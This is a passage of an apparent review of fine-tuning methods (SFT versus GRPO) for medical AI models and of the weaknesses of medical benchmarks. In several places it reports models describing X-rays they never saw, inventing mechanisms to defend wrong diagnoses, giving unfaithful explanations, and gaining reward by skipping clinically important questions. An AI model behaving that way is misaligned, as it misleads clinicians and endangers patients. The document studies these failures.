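SFT and GRPO differ in which questions the model learns from. In GRPO, if all the sampled answers to a question get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question about which answer is better. A model with a 1% chance of choosing the correct answer has only about a 4% chance of choosing it at least once in four attempts. SFT would make a large correction to such a model, because its loss is high for confident mistakes. With GRPO, the model learns mostly from questions it sometimes gets right, which may protect its existing abilities but makes GRPO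 a poor way to teach it an unfamiliar disease.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the explanation in the training data and proposes filtering the SFT examples to close the gap. GRPO already does some filtering, because a question provides no training signal when all its sampled answers get the same reward. Part of GRPO's advantage may therefore come from which examples it uses, and SFT could gain that part by filtering its own examples.

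### Tests on new kinds of image

For MedVLM-R1, Pan and colleagues started from Qwen2-VL-2B, a general-purpose model with two billion parameters. They trained it on 600 multiple-choice questions about MRI scans, once by SFT and once by GRPO. They then tested both versions on 300 new questions for each of three kinds of image.

| Accuracy (%) | MRI | CT | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 30.3 | 26.0 |
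| Untuned model | 61.7 | 50.7 | 53.0 |
| SFT on MRI | 94.0 | 54.3 | 34.0 |
| GRPO on MRI | 95.3 | 70.3 | 69.0 |

The fine-tuned models differ by only four questions on MRI, but by 48 on CT and 105 on X-ray. With 300 questions, each score has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the CT and X-ray gaps are too large to be due to the choice of questions. (The published average for the SFT model, 59.4%, would fit an MRI score of 90% better than 94%, but this does not affect the other two columns.)

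After SFT, the model scored 19 points lower on X-rays than before. SFT therefore damaged an ability the model already had, but Pan and colleagues did not identify a shortcut that worked on MRI scans and led to errors on X-rays. Their GRPO objective penalized moving away from the original model, partly to prevent this kind of forgetting, while their SFT objective was the ordinary loss, without this penalty. Developers can also constrain SFT to preserve pretrained features, so a fairer comparison would apply a similar constraint to both methods.

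Pan and colleagues also told the GRPO model to think through the question step by step, but told the SFT and untuned models to give only a letter. They give no score for the untuned model with the longer prompt, so some of GRPO's lead might come from the prompt. On the other hand, they scored the GRPO model more strictly, giving it no credit for a correct answer in the wrong place.

Some of the reasoning was also poor. One question included an image of a spine and offered stomach ulcer, nerve compression, cord pathology and liver cirrhosis as answers. The model ruled out the ulcer and cirrhosis because the image showed neither the stomach nor the liver, then correctly chose cord pathology without describing anything wrong with the cord. Other reasoning traces contained no analysis or pointed towards a different answer from the one the model chose. Models can sometimes answer benchmark questions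 without the image, which is a fault in the test. Performance fell substantially when questions came without options. This matters for rare diseases because doctors don't get a short list that is sure to include the right diagnosis.

Lai and colleagues ran a larger comparison with the same base model, using 88,996 questions about eight kinds of image, from CT scans to photographs of skin. They trained a separate model on each kind and tested it on all eight. Average accuracy was 38.1% for the untuned model, 54.1% with SFT and 69.9% with GRPO. SFT improved the average here, but by about half as much as GRPO.

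These averages include the kind of image that each model had trained on. In the published grid of results, the GRPO models averaged 96.7% on familiar kinds and 66.1% on unfamiliar ones. Lai and colleagues give no similar grid for SFT, so it isn't clear how much of the 16-point gap comes from unfamiliar images. In a second experiment, they trained models on one type of question, such as identifying anatomy or grading a lesion, and tested them on five types. GRPO again scored higher, with 74.6% compared with 63.4% for SFT. But GRPO models trained on other types got only 55% to 60% of disease-diagnosis questions right, while the model trained on diagnosis got 98%.

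Neither study tested rare diseases. Moving from MRI to X-ray changes the appearance of the whole image, but the questions may still be about familiar organs and common conditions. With a rare lung disease, the X-ray looks much like any other chest X-ray, but the model has seen few or no examples of the disease. Better transfer between kinds of image is therefore only weak evidence of better performance on rare diseases.

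### Whether the reasoning makes the difference

Lai and colleagues also trained a version of Med-R1 to give only the option letter, with no reward for an answer that included any reasoning. This version had an average accuracy of 72.5%, compared with 69.9% for the version that wrote out its reasoning. On unfamiliar kinds of image alone, the averages were 68.8% and 66.1%. The version without reasoning was slightly worse on ultrasound, and the two were almost level across types of question (75.2% and 74.6%).

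The letter-only version wrote no reasoning and learned only from final answers, yet it kept the whole advantage over SFT. This weakens the claim that GRPO works by making the model discover how to reason. Lai and colleagues suggest that, without good medical reasoning to learn from, models rely on what they learned in general pretraining, which can mislead them about medical images. Even the version that did write reasoning wrote less of it as training went on.

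Evidence from written medical records makes the original claim harder to defend. In *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Wu and Sun (2025) introduce a training recipe called EHRMIND and use it to train a three-billion-parameter language model to predict whether a patient would receive a particular diagnosis within a set period. In one experiment, they trained only on hyperlipidaemia, an excess of fats in the blood, and tested on heart attack, high blood pressure and pancreatic cancer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) transferred weakly. Reinforcement learning transferred substantially better, both alone and after SFT, and sometimes beat SFT on the target disease itself.

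The SFT examples in that experiment included reasoning traces written by a GPT model, while reinforcement learning rewarded only the final prediction. The SFT model transferred worse, the opposite of what we would expect if answer-only supervision were the main cause of poor transfer.

The experiment doesn't show what transferred. On hyperlipidaemia itself, balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for patients with and without the diagnosis, was only 59.9% after reinforcement learning and 58.6% after SFT, compared with 50% by chance. The model may have learned more about reading medical records and giving a usable prediction than about hyperlipidaemia. Lin and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning alone led to much shorter reasoning, and that models often went straight to the prediction. They suggest that in one diagnosis task the model might have gained reward through shallow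 decision rules.

A cleaner test would use SFT throughout and change only what the model learns to write. Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) did this with 2,000 chest X-rays in *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*. They fine-tuned MedGemma-4B, which has had medical pretraining, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general-purpose model. The models learned to write only the labels in one format, and reasoning as well in the other three. Gemini 2.5 was given the correct labels and wrote the reasoning traces, and radiologists reviewed a sample of 100 while the team refined the instructions. The team tested the models on 500 validation images.

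| What the model learned to write | MedGemma micro-F1 | MedGemma macro-F1 | Qwen micro-F1 | Qwen macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.461 | 0.241 | 0.249 | 0.080 |
| Short analysis, then labels | 0.415 | 0.253 | 0.200 | 0.131 |
| Radiologist-style narrative | 0.376 | 0.180 | 0.264 | 0.075 |
| Twelve-step checklist | 0.293 | 0.139 | 0.371 | 0.208 |

For MedGemma, training on labels alone gave the best micro-F1, and training with a short analysis gave the best macro-F1. Because macro-F1 is more sensitive to infrequent labels, Berger and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning helps with rarer conditions, but the difference in macro-F1 is only 0.012. Training with the narrative or the checklist gave much worse results than labels alone. The scoring program could not parse about a fifth of the narrative model's outputs, which lowered that model's scores.

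Reasoning made a bigger difference to Qwen. The twelve-step checklist raised its macro-F1 from 0.080 to 0.208, perhaps because it gave a model without medical pretraining a systematic way to examine an X-ray. Adding reasoning can therefore help with infrequent labels, but the benefit depends on the model and the form of the reasoning. Berger and colleagues selected their training images so that every label appeared in at least 5% of them, which is far more often than a rare disease would appear.

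### When GRPO reduced transfer

Berger and colleagues then further trained the MedGemma model that had learned to write a short analysis, using GRPO and another 1,000 X-rays. They call the result ChexReason. The main part of the reward was the overlap between the predicted and correct labels. If the correct labels were pneumonia and pleural effusion and the model predicted pneumonia and oedema, it would score one third, because the two lists contain three different labels and share one.

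All the training images came from the MIMIC-CXR dataset. The test images came from Stanford Hospital's CheXpert dataset and the NIH collection, so both tests are external validation. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR share the same 14 labels. The NIH dataset uses a different set, and Berger and colleagues tested only nine labels that they could match. The last row of the table below averages their published CheXpert scores for those nine labels.

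| Macro-F1 | Untuned MedGemma | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, 14 labels (518 images) | 0.362 | 0.282 | 0.346 |
| NIH, nine labels (488 images) | 0.243 | 0.299 | 0.243 |
| CheXpert, the same nine labels | 0.302 | 0.264 | 0.274 |

GRPO raised the CheXpert score but undid SFT's improvement on the NIH images. Berger and colleagues conclude that GRPO fitted the model to labelling conventions that its training data shares with CheXpert, instead of teaching it signs of disease that would apply to any dataset. They add that carefully designed SFT may suit hospitals better than reinforcement learning.

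The scores for individual labels weaken part of this conclusion. About two thirds of the CheXpert gain came from one label, lung opacity, whose F1 rose from 0.161 to 0.743. The NIH test does not include that label. On the nine labels that both tests share, GRPO raised the CheXpert score by only 0.01. The loss on the NIH images therefore came with little sign of a general improvement on CheXpert.

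The NIH loss is broader, since F1 fell for seven of the nine labels. But most of the earlier gain from SFT came from pneumothorax, where F1 rose from zero to 0.416. Without pneumothorax, SFT barely improved the model's score on the NIH images, from 0.273 to 0.284, and GRPO then lowered it to 0.234, below the untuned model. Because there are fewer than 500 images and some labels are uncommon, a few patients could change these figures noticeably.

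Berger and colleagues see the same pattern in NV-Reason-CXR-3B, a larger Nvidia project that also combined SFT with GRPO. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.755 on CheXpert to 0.297 on the NIH images. The drop shows that the CheXpert score greatly overstated how well the model would do elsewhere, but not that GRPO harmed the model. On the NIH images, NV-Reason about matched the best model in the comparison. Nvidia built NV-Reason on a Qwen2.5 model, and the Qwen2.5 model in the comparison scored only 0.062 on the same images.

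The studies' different training targets make these results easier to reconcile with those of MedVLM-R1. Pan's team compared SFT and GRPO, both on final answers, and GRPO transferred better. Berger's SFT model learned from reasoning traces, and its transfer got worse when GRPO then rewarded correct labels. Berger's chest X-ray results are therefore compatible with the view that training on final answers encourages shortcuts, but they are evidence against the further claim that reinforcement learning prevents them.

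### What a model can already answer

Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, asked whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new or only makes them give their existing correct answers more reliably. They measured this with Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K sampled answers is right. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, then

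Pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

A model that is right 10% of the time has a Pass@16 of 81%. GRPO could probably improve it a lot, since most groups of 16 answers would include a correct one to reward. If the model were right only 0.01% of the time, its Pass@16 would be 0.16%, and GRPO would almost never have a correct answer to reward.

Jeddi and colleagues compared three seven-billion-parameter models on 12 medical image-classification tasks. One was a general-purpose model, another had extensive medical SFT, and the third had medical reinforcement learning. The SFT model had higher Pass@K and higher single-answer accuracy. On blood-cell images, it was right 76% of the time, compared with 13% for the general-purpose model and 14% for the reinforcement-learning model. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, the figures were 86%, 51% and 62%. The reinforcement-learning model often had lower Pass@K than the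 general-purpose model, which suggests that its range of answers had narrowed.

The SFT model's image encoder had also improved. When the researchers froze each encoder and trained a simple classifier on its output, the SFT model did better than the general-purpose model on most tasks, while reinforcement learning brought no consistent gain. Chu and colleagues, by contrast, had found that reinforcement learning improved visual recognition in the card game. The medical comparison is limited evidence about the methods because other groups had trained the SFT and reinforcement-learning models on different data, which may explain some of the difference.

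Jeddi and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled experiment. They applied a version of GRPO to both the general-purpose model and the SFT model, using one task for each of three kinds of image. Accuracy improved on the training task and often on closely related ones, such as recognising the same organs from a different view. It improved less when a model trained on organs was tested on pneumonia, and changed little when a model was tested on a different kind of image. Pass@16 sometimes fell, especially for the model without SFT.

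This conflicts with the large gains across image types in Med-R1. One possible reason is that Med-R1's questions all came from one benchmark, so a model could learn the benchmark's question style on CT scans and apply it to skin photographs. Jeddi and colleagues asked models to sort images into a different set of classes for each task, which left less to carry over. The models also differed in size and starting ability.

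Pass@K can be misleading when there are few options. Someone choosing at random between two diagnoses would almost certainly be right at least once in 16 attempts. With eight options, the chance is still 88%. A fall in Pass@16 may therefore mean only that a model has stopped guessing. Lin and colleagues dealt with this by counting a case as one the model could solve only if its correct answers were frequent and consistent. With two possible answers, at least eight of 12 attempts had to be right.

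Their results on medical calculations support the idea that reinforcement learning works only when the model can already solve some of the problems. Across seven categories of calculation, the untuned model's Pass@12 on the training questions strongly predicted how much reinforcement learning would help (R² = 0.91). Reinforcement learning failed most clearly on converting doses between drugs, where the untuned model's Pass@12 was 3.4% and test accuracy stayed at 7.5%. SFT on about 2,000 worked examples from all seven categories, including 160 dose conversions, raised this accuracy to 75%, and reinforcement learning after that raised it to 80%.

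The same problem can affect one class within a task. When the model classified patients as eligible for a clinical trial, excluded from it or irrelevant to it, it almost never recognised the irrelevant cases consistently before training. After reinforcement learning alone, its F1 for that class was 0.5%, although its overall scores had improved a lot. SFT raised it to 38%. Similarly, a model could improve on average but still never diagnose a rare disease.

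Jeddi and colleagues recommend applying reinforcement learning only after SFT has made Pass@K reasonably high. They tried this by training the medical SFT model on 8,000 more questions with a form of GRPO. Its average accuracy on six medical benchmarks rose from 62.2% to 64.9%. The gain is modest, but it suggests that reinforcement learning after SFT need not cause the harm that Berger's team found. None of the six scores measures accuracy on rare diseases separately.

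### Attempts to repair a weakness on rare cases

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) gave a model a weakness on rare cases and tried to correct it. The model, a text-only version of MedGemma-4B, played a clinician seeing a simulated patient with a chest or abdominal complaint. It could ask about one finding at a time and then had to choose an action, such as emergency treatment. Its score was the value of that action for the patient minus 0.03 for each question.

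They first fine-tuned the model on example consultations after removing 70% of the high-risk ones. On 200 new cases, its average score was a respectable 0.337, but on the 14 high-risk cases it averaged −0.285. When the model attempted each high-risk case 12 times, however, it produced at least one nearly optimal consultation for every case, so GRPO had good examples to reinforce.

Murphy and Saenz tried two forms of GRPO designed to encourage better questions. One gave extra reward for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition, and the other trained the model to gather information and choose an action in separate phases.

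| Model | Score, all cases | Score, high-risk cases | High-risk cases with a nearly optimal attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with few high-risk examples | 0.337 | −0.285 | 14 of 14 |
| Then GRPO with extra reward for useful questions | 0.236 | 0.092 | 2 of 14 |
| Then GRPO with separate phases | 0.292 | 0.040 | 5 of 14 |

Both methods improved the average result for high-risk patients, but the scores remained low. In one high-risk case that Murphy and Saenz describe, the ideal consultation scored 0.83, while admitting the patient after a single question scored 0.17. Both methods also lowered the average over all cases and made nearly optimal consultations much rarer in the high-risk group. The model with extra reward for useful questions asked too few, and the one with separate phases asked too many. Each result comes from a single training run on invented patients, so it shows that this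 kind of repair can fail, but not how often.

Their other experiments show what can happen when the reward depends only on the outcome and a penalty for asking questions. In one task, the model had to decide whether to renew a prescription, and SFT had already taught it to gather information carefully. Outcome-only GRPO raised its overall score from 0.318 to 0.431 and reduced the average number of questions from 2.8 to 1.3, but its score on high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032. There were only seven of these patients, but the result illustrates how a model can gain reward on common cases by skipping the questions that matter in rare ones. Pan's and Lai's teams made much the same criticism of SFT.

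Rewarding the whole consultation does not clearly solve the problem either. In *KlinikeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to question a simulated patient, order tests and make a diagnosis. They first used SFT on complete consultations in which stronger models had succeeded. On 50 held-out cases, this raised diagnostic accuracy from 26% to 39% and the share of essential topics the model asked about from 40% to 78%. GRPO then raised accuracy to 44% when it rewarded only the diagnosis and to 42% when it also rewarded the questions and tests. With so few cases, both the gains over SFT and the difference between the two rewards could be due to chance.

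The models in all these training experiments were small, with two to seven billion parameters. Pan and colleagues suspect that size limited how well their model reasoned. Fang and colleagues tested 31 leading models without further training, and the best correctly diagnosed 90.7% of the full set of 333 cases. A model that starts with more medical knowledge would more often produce a correct answer for GRPO to reward, so reinforcement learning might help it with diseases that a small model never mentions.

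Murphy and Saenz also removed every high-risk consultation from the SFT data, and the model then never chose emergency treatment in its sampled attempts. Changing the reward could not help, because there were no correct decisions to reinforce. They suggest adding supervised examples of the missing cases or sampling high-risk cases more often. Both require developers to know which cases are missing and to have some examples of them.

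## The case that medical benchmarks reward surface cues

The gains claimed for GRPO, like many of those claimed for SFT, are mostly higher scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers that developers use to compare models. Critics of medical benchmarks argue that the wording of a question often gives away the answer, so a fine-tuned model can score well by learning these cues without learning to diagnose. Accuracy doesn't measure this difference, because a correct answer counts the same however the model reached it.

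On this view, benchmarks hide failures, since a model that ignores the X-ray may still score well and its developers will see no reason to look further. Benchmarks may also help cause failures, because many come with a training set whose questions were written in the same way as the test questions, and fine-tuning on that set teaches the model any cues the two sets share.

### A chest X-ray exam taken without the X-rays

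*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether medical benchmarks reward surface cues. It used ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four US health systems. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model that cannot accept images, by ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 of the public training questions with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test, it beat all the leading general-purpose models in the comparison, which can accept images, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations described X-rays it had never received, and some were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

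The base model was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so its pretraining data is unlikely to have included the test questions. The model must have learned from the training questions which answers tend to go with particular wordings and sets of four options. This is a shortcut rather than overfitting, because the patterns also held for new questions from the same source. They would not help diagnose a patient, because a patient's X-ray doesn't come with a worded question and answer options.

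The comparison favours the text-only model in one respect, since it had trained on 100,000 questions from the same benchmark and the radiologists had not. A fairer test of what X-rays contribute would be to fine-tune one vision-language model on the same questions twice, once with the images and once without. If the two versions scored about the same, that would show that fine-tuning on ReXVQA teaches a model very little about reading X-rays.

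### How much of a score remains without images

Asadi and colleagues also tested four frontier models on six benchmarks, three of them medical, by sending the usual questions without the images and without mentioning that anything was missing. They summarise the result in a mirage score:

mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%

The models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top of that range.

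Guessing can inflate a mirage score, which divides a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. A model that gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right with images and guesses at random without them would score 71%, even if the wording gave no clue to the answer. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 was right 43.9% of the time without images and 65.5% with them, a mirage score of 67%. Subtracting the 20 percentage points expected from guessing from both accuracies lowers the score to 52%. The published counts for Gemini-3-Pro on the same benchmark, 37.9% and 77.8%, give a mirage score of 49% even before that correction. This seems to conflict with the team's statement that every model's accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them.

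Even a very high mirage score is mainly a finding about the benchmark. It shows how many marks a model can get without the images, but a model that can guess most answers from the text could still use an image when it has one. Asadi and colleagues explicitly do not claim that models never use images.

They tried to separate the two by removing every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro or Gemini-3-Pro had answered correctly without its image. This left 514 of the 2,000 MedXpertQA-MM questions. With images, the three models got between 39% and 52% of these right, well above chance, so they were using some information from the images. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, accuracy on the remaining questions was only 15% to 23%. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks they filtered this way, so a developer who chose a model by its original score might have chosen a different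 one by its score on the remaining questions.

However, the cleaning also discards questions that models answer correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions. The cleaning also keeps questions on which each model's habitual guess is wrong, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The cleaned scores therefore probably understate how well the models interpret images, and Asadi and colleagues recommend using them only to compare the models involved in the cleaning.

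Accuracy also depends on whether the model is told that the image is missing. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 this and asked for its best guess, accuracy fell in most question categories. Benchmark developers often use similar instructions to find questions that a model can answer from text alone, so they may miss some. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model answering as though it had an image uses patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess, though they did not examine the model's internals to confirm this.

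### What models do when they have the image

Some benchmarks leave far fewer clues to the answer in the text. *RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues, 2026) uses CT and MRI scans that experts had already labelled, and its test set has 1,000 images and 9,000 questions. Wrong options for a question about disease come from the same part of the body as the right one, so a model can't rule out an option just because it belongs to another part, such as a knee injury in a question about the brain. Every such question also includes the option "no pathology seen".

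Without the images, models answered 2% to 10% of the open-ended questions in RadImageNet-VQA correctly, compared with 11.5% to 33% on two older benchmarks, VQA-RAD and SLAKE. The older benchmarks include questions that don't require a scan, such as which organ belongs to the urinary system. Multiple-choice accuracy on RadImageNet-VQA fell to about 25%, chance level for four options.

Without an image, the medical model MedGemma nearly always chose "no pathology seen". Since 281 of the 1,000 test images are normal, a model that always gave that answer would score 28% while missing all 719 abnormal scans. GPT-5 and another general-purpose model spread their answers more evenly. With images, MedGemma seemed to favor answers that named a disease. Its accuracy on questions about disease was 61% without "no pathology seen" as an option and 50% when it was always included. Lingshu-7B, another medical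 model, fell from 59% to 49%, while two general-purpose models did slightly better with the extra option. Butsanets and colleagues conclude that the medical models tend to treat scans as showing disease, perhaps because most medical questions they were trained on were about disease.

Fine-tuning three models on RadImageNet-VQA's training set raised their accuracy on open-ended disease questions from 10–16% to 39–43%. This is evidence against the strongest form of the view that medical benchmarks reward surface cues, because the wording of these questions reveals little about the answers. Some of the gain probably came from learning the dataset's vocabulary. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA-OneVision identified the body part in a scan 89% of the time when it could choose from a list, but only 48% of the time when it had to name the part itself. Fine-tuning raised the second figure to 99%. Lingshu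 also became more likely to report disease. Its accuracy rose from 57% to 84% when the correct answer was "yes" but fell from 79% to 65% when it was "no".

The near-chance result is also limited because Butsanets and colleagues withheld the images from models that had not been trained on RadImageNet-VQA's questions, whereas Asadi's text-only model had been trained on ReXVQA's. The two benchmarks can't be compared directly until someone fine-tunes a text-only model on RadImageNet-VQA's 6.75 million training questions. Withholding the images also can't detect confounders within them, such as the traces of a particular scanner.

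More recent evidence comes from *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (Hao and Floresca, 2026), which took cases that MedGemma had answered correctly and confidently, then added noise or blur in steps until the image was completely black. The model could decline to answer at any point. The cases were photographs of retinas and skin lesions, and yes-or-no questions from VQA-RAD.

As noise increased until the images were black, no retinal or skin case stayed correct at every step, which suggests that MedGemma had been using those images. On VQA-RAD, 37 of 128 cases stayed correct throughout, and the right answer to 34 of those was "no". The question's wording also seemed to matter when the image was clear. MedGemma was more likely to be confidently correct on VQA-RAD when the question alone made the right answer more probable, although the association was moderate (AUROC 0.68).

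The order of the options had a larger effect. Given a black image, MedGemma declined to answer in all 256 retinal cases with the options in their original order but in none when Hao and Floresca reversed them, so the refusals are weak evidence of good judgement. On 120 clear VQA-RAD images, it answered "no" to 66% of questions in the original order and "yes" to 78% in reverse. Of the skin cases it had answered correctly and confidently, it did so again in only 40% after the reversal, although the images were unchanged. Some of that loss is expected because the researchers had selected cases on which the model did well in the original order. They left LLaVA-Med, another medically fine-tuned model, out of the main analysis because it gave too few confident, correct answers to clear images (2% on VQA-RAD and none on the other two sets). It also chose the same letter for almost every image, though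 a poorly matched prompt might explain both results.

### Exams with no images

Researchers test for surface cues in written cases by altering the question. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now correct for 68 of them. The team then gave both versions to six general-purpose models without medical fine-tuning and asked them to reason step by step.

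| Model | Original questions (%) | Altered questions (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2 | 61.8 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6 | 58.8 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 48.5 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9 | 42.6 | 38.2 |

(The article's text assigns three of these falls to different models, but the table's figures agree with its counts.)

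Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through the case would do equally well on both versions, because the medicine hasn't changed. But the altered version does change the task, since a model must reject every option that names something specific instead of only recognising the best one. The test is still relevant to rare diseases, because a patient with an unusual condition may have none of the diagnoses that a doctor or software first lists.

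Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, tested whether models could answer medical questions without the relevant medical knowledge. A physician invented an organ called the Glianorex, with its own hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then each wrote a textbook about it and a set of four-option questions, 488 in total, which they also translated into French. No model saw the textbooks before the exam. The models averaged 64%, while two physicians, who hadn't seen the textbooks either, each scored 27% on a sample of 100 questions, about what guessing would give.

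Another model, DeepSeek-V3, chose correctly 46.5% of the time when given only the options, compared with 70% when given the complete questions. In its written reasoning, it sometimes favoured an option because it was more specific than the others or sounded like the way examiners phrase a right answer. It also applied facts about real autoimmune diseases to the invented ones. This sometimes produced the right answer, and it is hard to call it reliance on a surface cue, since a doctor facing an unfamiliar disease might reason the same way.

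Two of the models were versions of Mistral-7B fine-tuned for medicine. They did better than Mistral-7B on the English questions but not on the French ones. Medical training could not have taught them about the Glianorex, so the English gain suggests that their fine-tuning, which included multiple-choice questions, had made them better at taking exams in English. Griot and colleagues point to a similar pattern on real medical benchmarks. Meerkat-7B, one of the two models, trained on exam questions and improved on its base model by 18.6%, while Meditron-7B, which trained on a much larger body of clinical text, improved by only 4%. The comparison is loose because Meerkat-7B and Meditron-7B had different base models.

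The main weakness of the experiment is that language models wrote the questions. They may phrase right answers in a way that other language models recognise and physicians don't, so we can't use the 64% to estimate how many marks a model could gain this way on an exam written by people.

Questions based on human-written cases can also contain surface cues. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images*, built a benchmark from Eurorad, an online collection of teaching cases submitted by radiologists. The answer options came from the radiologists' own lists of possible diagnoses. In more than half the cases, the correct option was the longest of the five, probably because the radiologists described the true diagnosis in more detail. Always choosing the longest option would therefore have beaten random guessing, and models scored 5 to 10 points higher on those cases.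 The team removed cases to reduce the imbalance. They had already discarded 1,074 cases that four large text-only models all solved without images. They had then discarded another 180 that four small language models all solved after supervised fine-tuning, which a check using only untuned models would have missed.

### Memorised questions

A model may also do well because it has memorised the question. Unlike the cues above, which help with any new question written in the same style, memorisation helps only with the text the model has stored. It is a form of overfitting, but an ordinary test will not detect it if the test questions were in the training data.

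Much medical benchmark material is public, so models may have seen it in pretraining. VQA-RAD's images and Eurorad's cases, for example, come from open websites. Asadi and colleagues tested Gemini-3-Pro without images and found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised its accuracy on two benchmarks. They suggest that the model had learned the benchmarks' typical patterns and perhaps seen some test questions. Either could explain the gain, so the result doesn't measure how much the model had memorised.

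The altered MedQA questions are only slightly more informative. A model that had memorised the text of the right answer would do worse when that text was removed, but so would a model that tends to avoid choosing "none of the other answers". The experiment also cannot show whether medical fine-tuning adds to the problem, because none of the six models had been fine-tuned on medical data. To find out, researchers could compare a fine-tuned model's accuracy on questions from its training set with its accuracy on equally difficult unseen questions, and run the same comparison on the base model. A large gap only in the fine-tuned model would suggest memorisation.

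Journals and teaching collections publish cases of rare diseases because they are unusual, so a model that names the right disease in a published case may be recalling that case. It could still miss the same disease in a new patient whose symptoms appear in a different order or whose notes leave some out.

### Whether the altered questions are fair

Defenders of the models can reply that a lower score on a harder test is not surprising. People also do worse on trick questions, and Bedi and colleagues did not test physicians on their altered version, so nobody knows how large a drop would be normal.

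*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents mARC-QA, a set of questions written to exploit the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar cue triggers a habitual answer and stops people from seeing a better one. In one question, a patient who takes blood thinners is less alert than usual. The habitual response is to order a head scan to look for bleeding in the brain, but the patient has anencephaly and has no brain in which a bleed could occur. The right answer is to gather more information. Kim and colleagues found that o1 and models from the Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families, all general-purpose, did poorly compared with physicians and were overconfident.

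Later models did much better. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, tested models released up to late 2025 on the 100 questions. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%, compared with an average of 66% for five physicians. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast did about as well as the physicians, while models that don't reason at length before answering still did badly. Of the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, Claude Opus 4.1 consistently answered 11 correctly.

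Both parts of the reply have some support. Physicians scored only 66%, so the questions are hard for people too, and newer reasoning models lose less accuracy, as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini also did in the test by Bedi and colleagues. But the improvement might have more than one cause. About half the mARC-QA questions offer an option to seek more information, so a model that had become more cautious overall could score higher without reasoning more flexibly. Asadi and colleagues warn that public benchmarks end up in the pretraining data of later models, which could also have raised the scores.

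Reasoning models also have this problem. *MedEinst* (2026), a diagnostic benchmark with similar traps, analyses the mistakes of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which are also general-purpose. The models sometimes never mentioned the decisive finding, or noticed it but still chose the most likely disease. More advanced models such as GPT-5 also invented mechanisms to reconcile the contradictory evidence with the wrong diagnosis. These could easily persuade a doctor checking the reasoning.

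*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that explanations for correct clinical answers were often less faithful than those for incorrect ones, meaning that the factors they cited had less influence on the answer. A developer therefore can't assume that a highly accurate model's explanations show how it reached its answers.

The reply is weakest for small fine-tuned models, which are the main concern of this debate. The improvement on mARC-QA comes entirely from large general-purpose models, so it doesn't show that a small model stays as flexible after a hospital fine-tunes it on thousands of exam questions. The text-only ReXVQA model suggests that such training can very efficiently teach a model to score well on the exam.

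### Why rare diagnoses suffer most

Text cues tend to favour common diseases. When Butsanets and colleagues removed the images, Lingshu often answered with a common condition of the body part in the question, such as pneumonia for the lung or osteoarthritis for the knee. A model that relies on these cues will misdiagnose nearly everyone with a rare disease, even though it will be right about many patients with common ones.

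Those errors will barely change the benchmark score. About 40 of the 97 disease labels in RadImageNet-VQA have only three test images each. A model that missed all three for one label would lose 0.3 percentage points on any one type of disease question, less than it might gain from slightly better guesses about common diseases. As with MedVLM-R1, scores also depended on whether the models were given a list of options. After fine-tuning, the three models scored between 50% and 60% on disease questions with options, compared with about 40% when they had to name the disease themselves.

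Weak benchmarks better explain why developers overlook failures on rare diseases than why those failures happen. RadImageNet-VQA removes most of the help that models get from the text, and its training set is very large, yet fine-tuned models still struggled with some uncommon findings. One was injury to the Lisfranc ligament in the foot, which has 37 images in the training set, compared with 76,222 for damaged cartilage.

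## The case that rare diseases fail because examples are few

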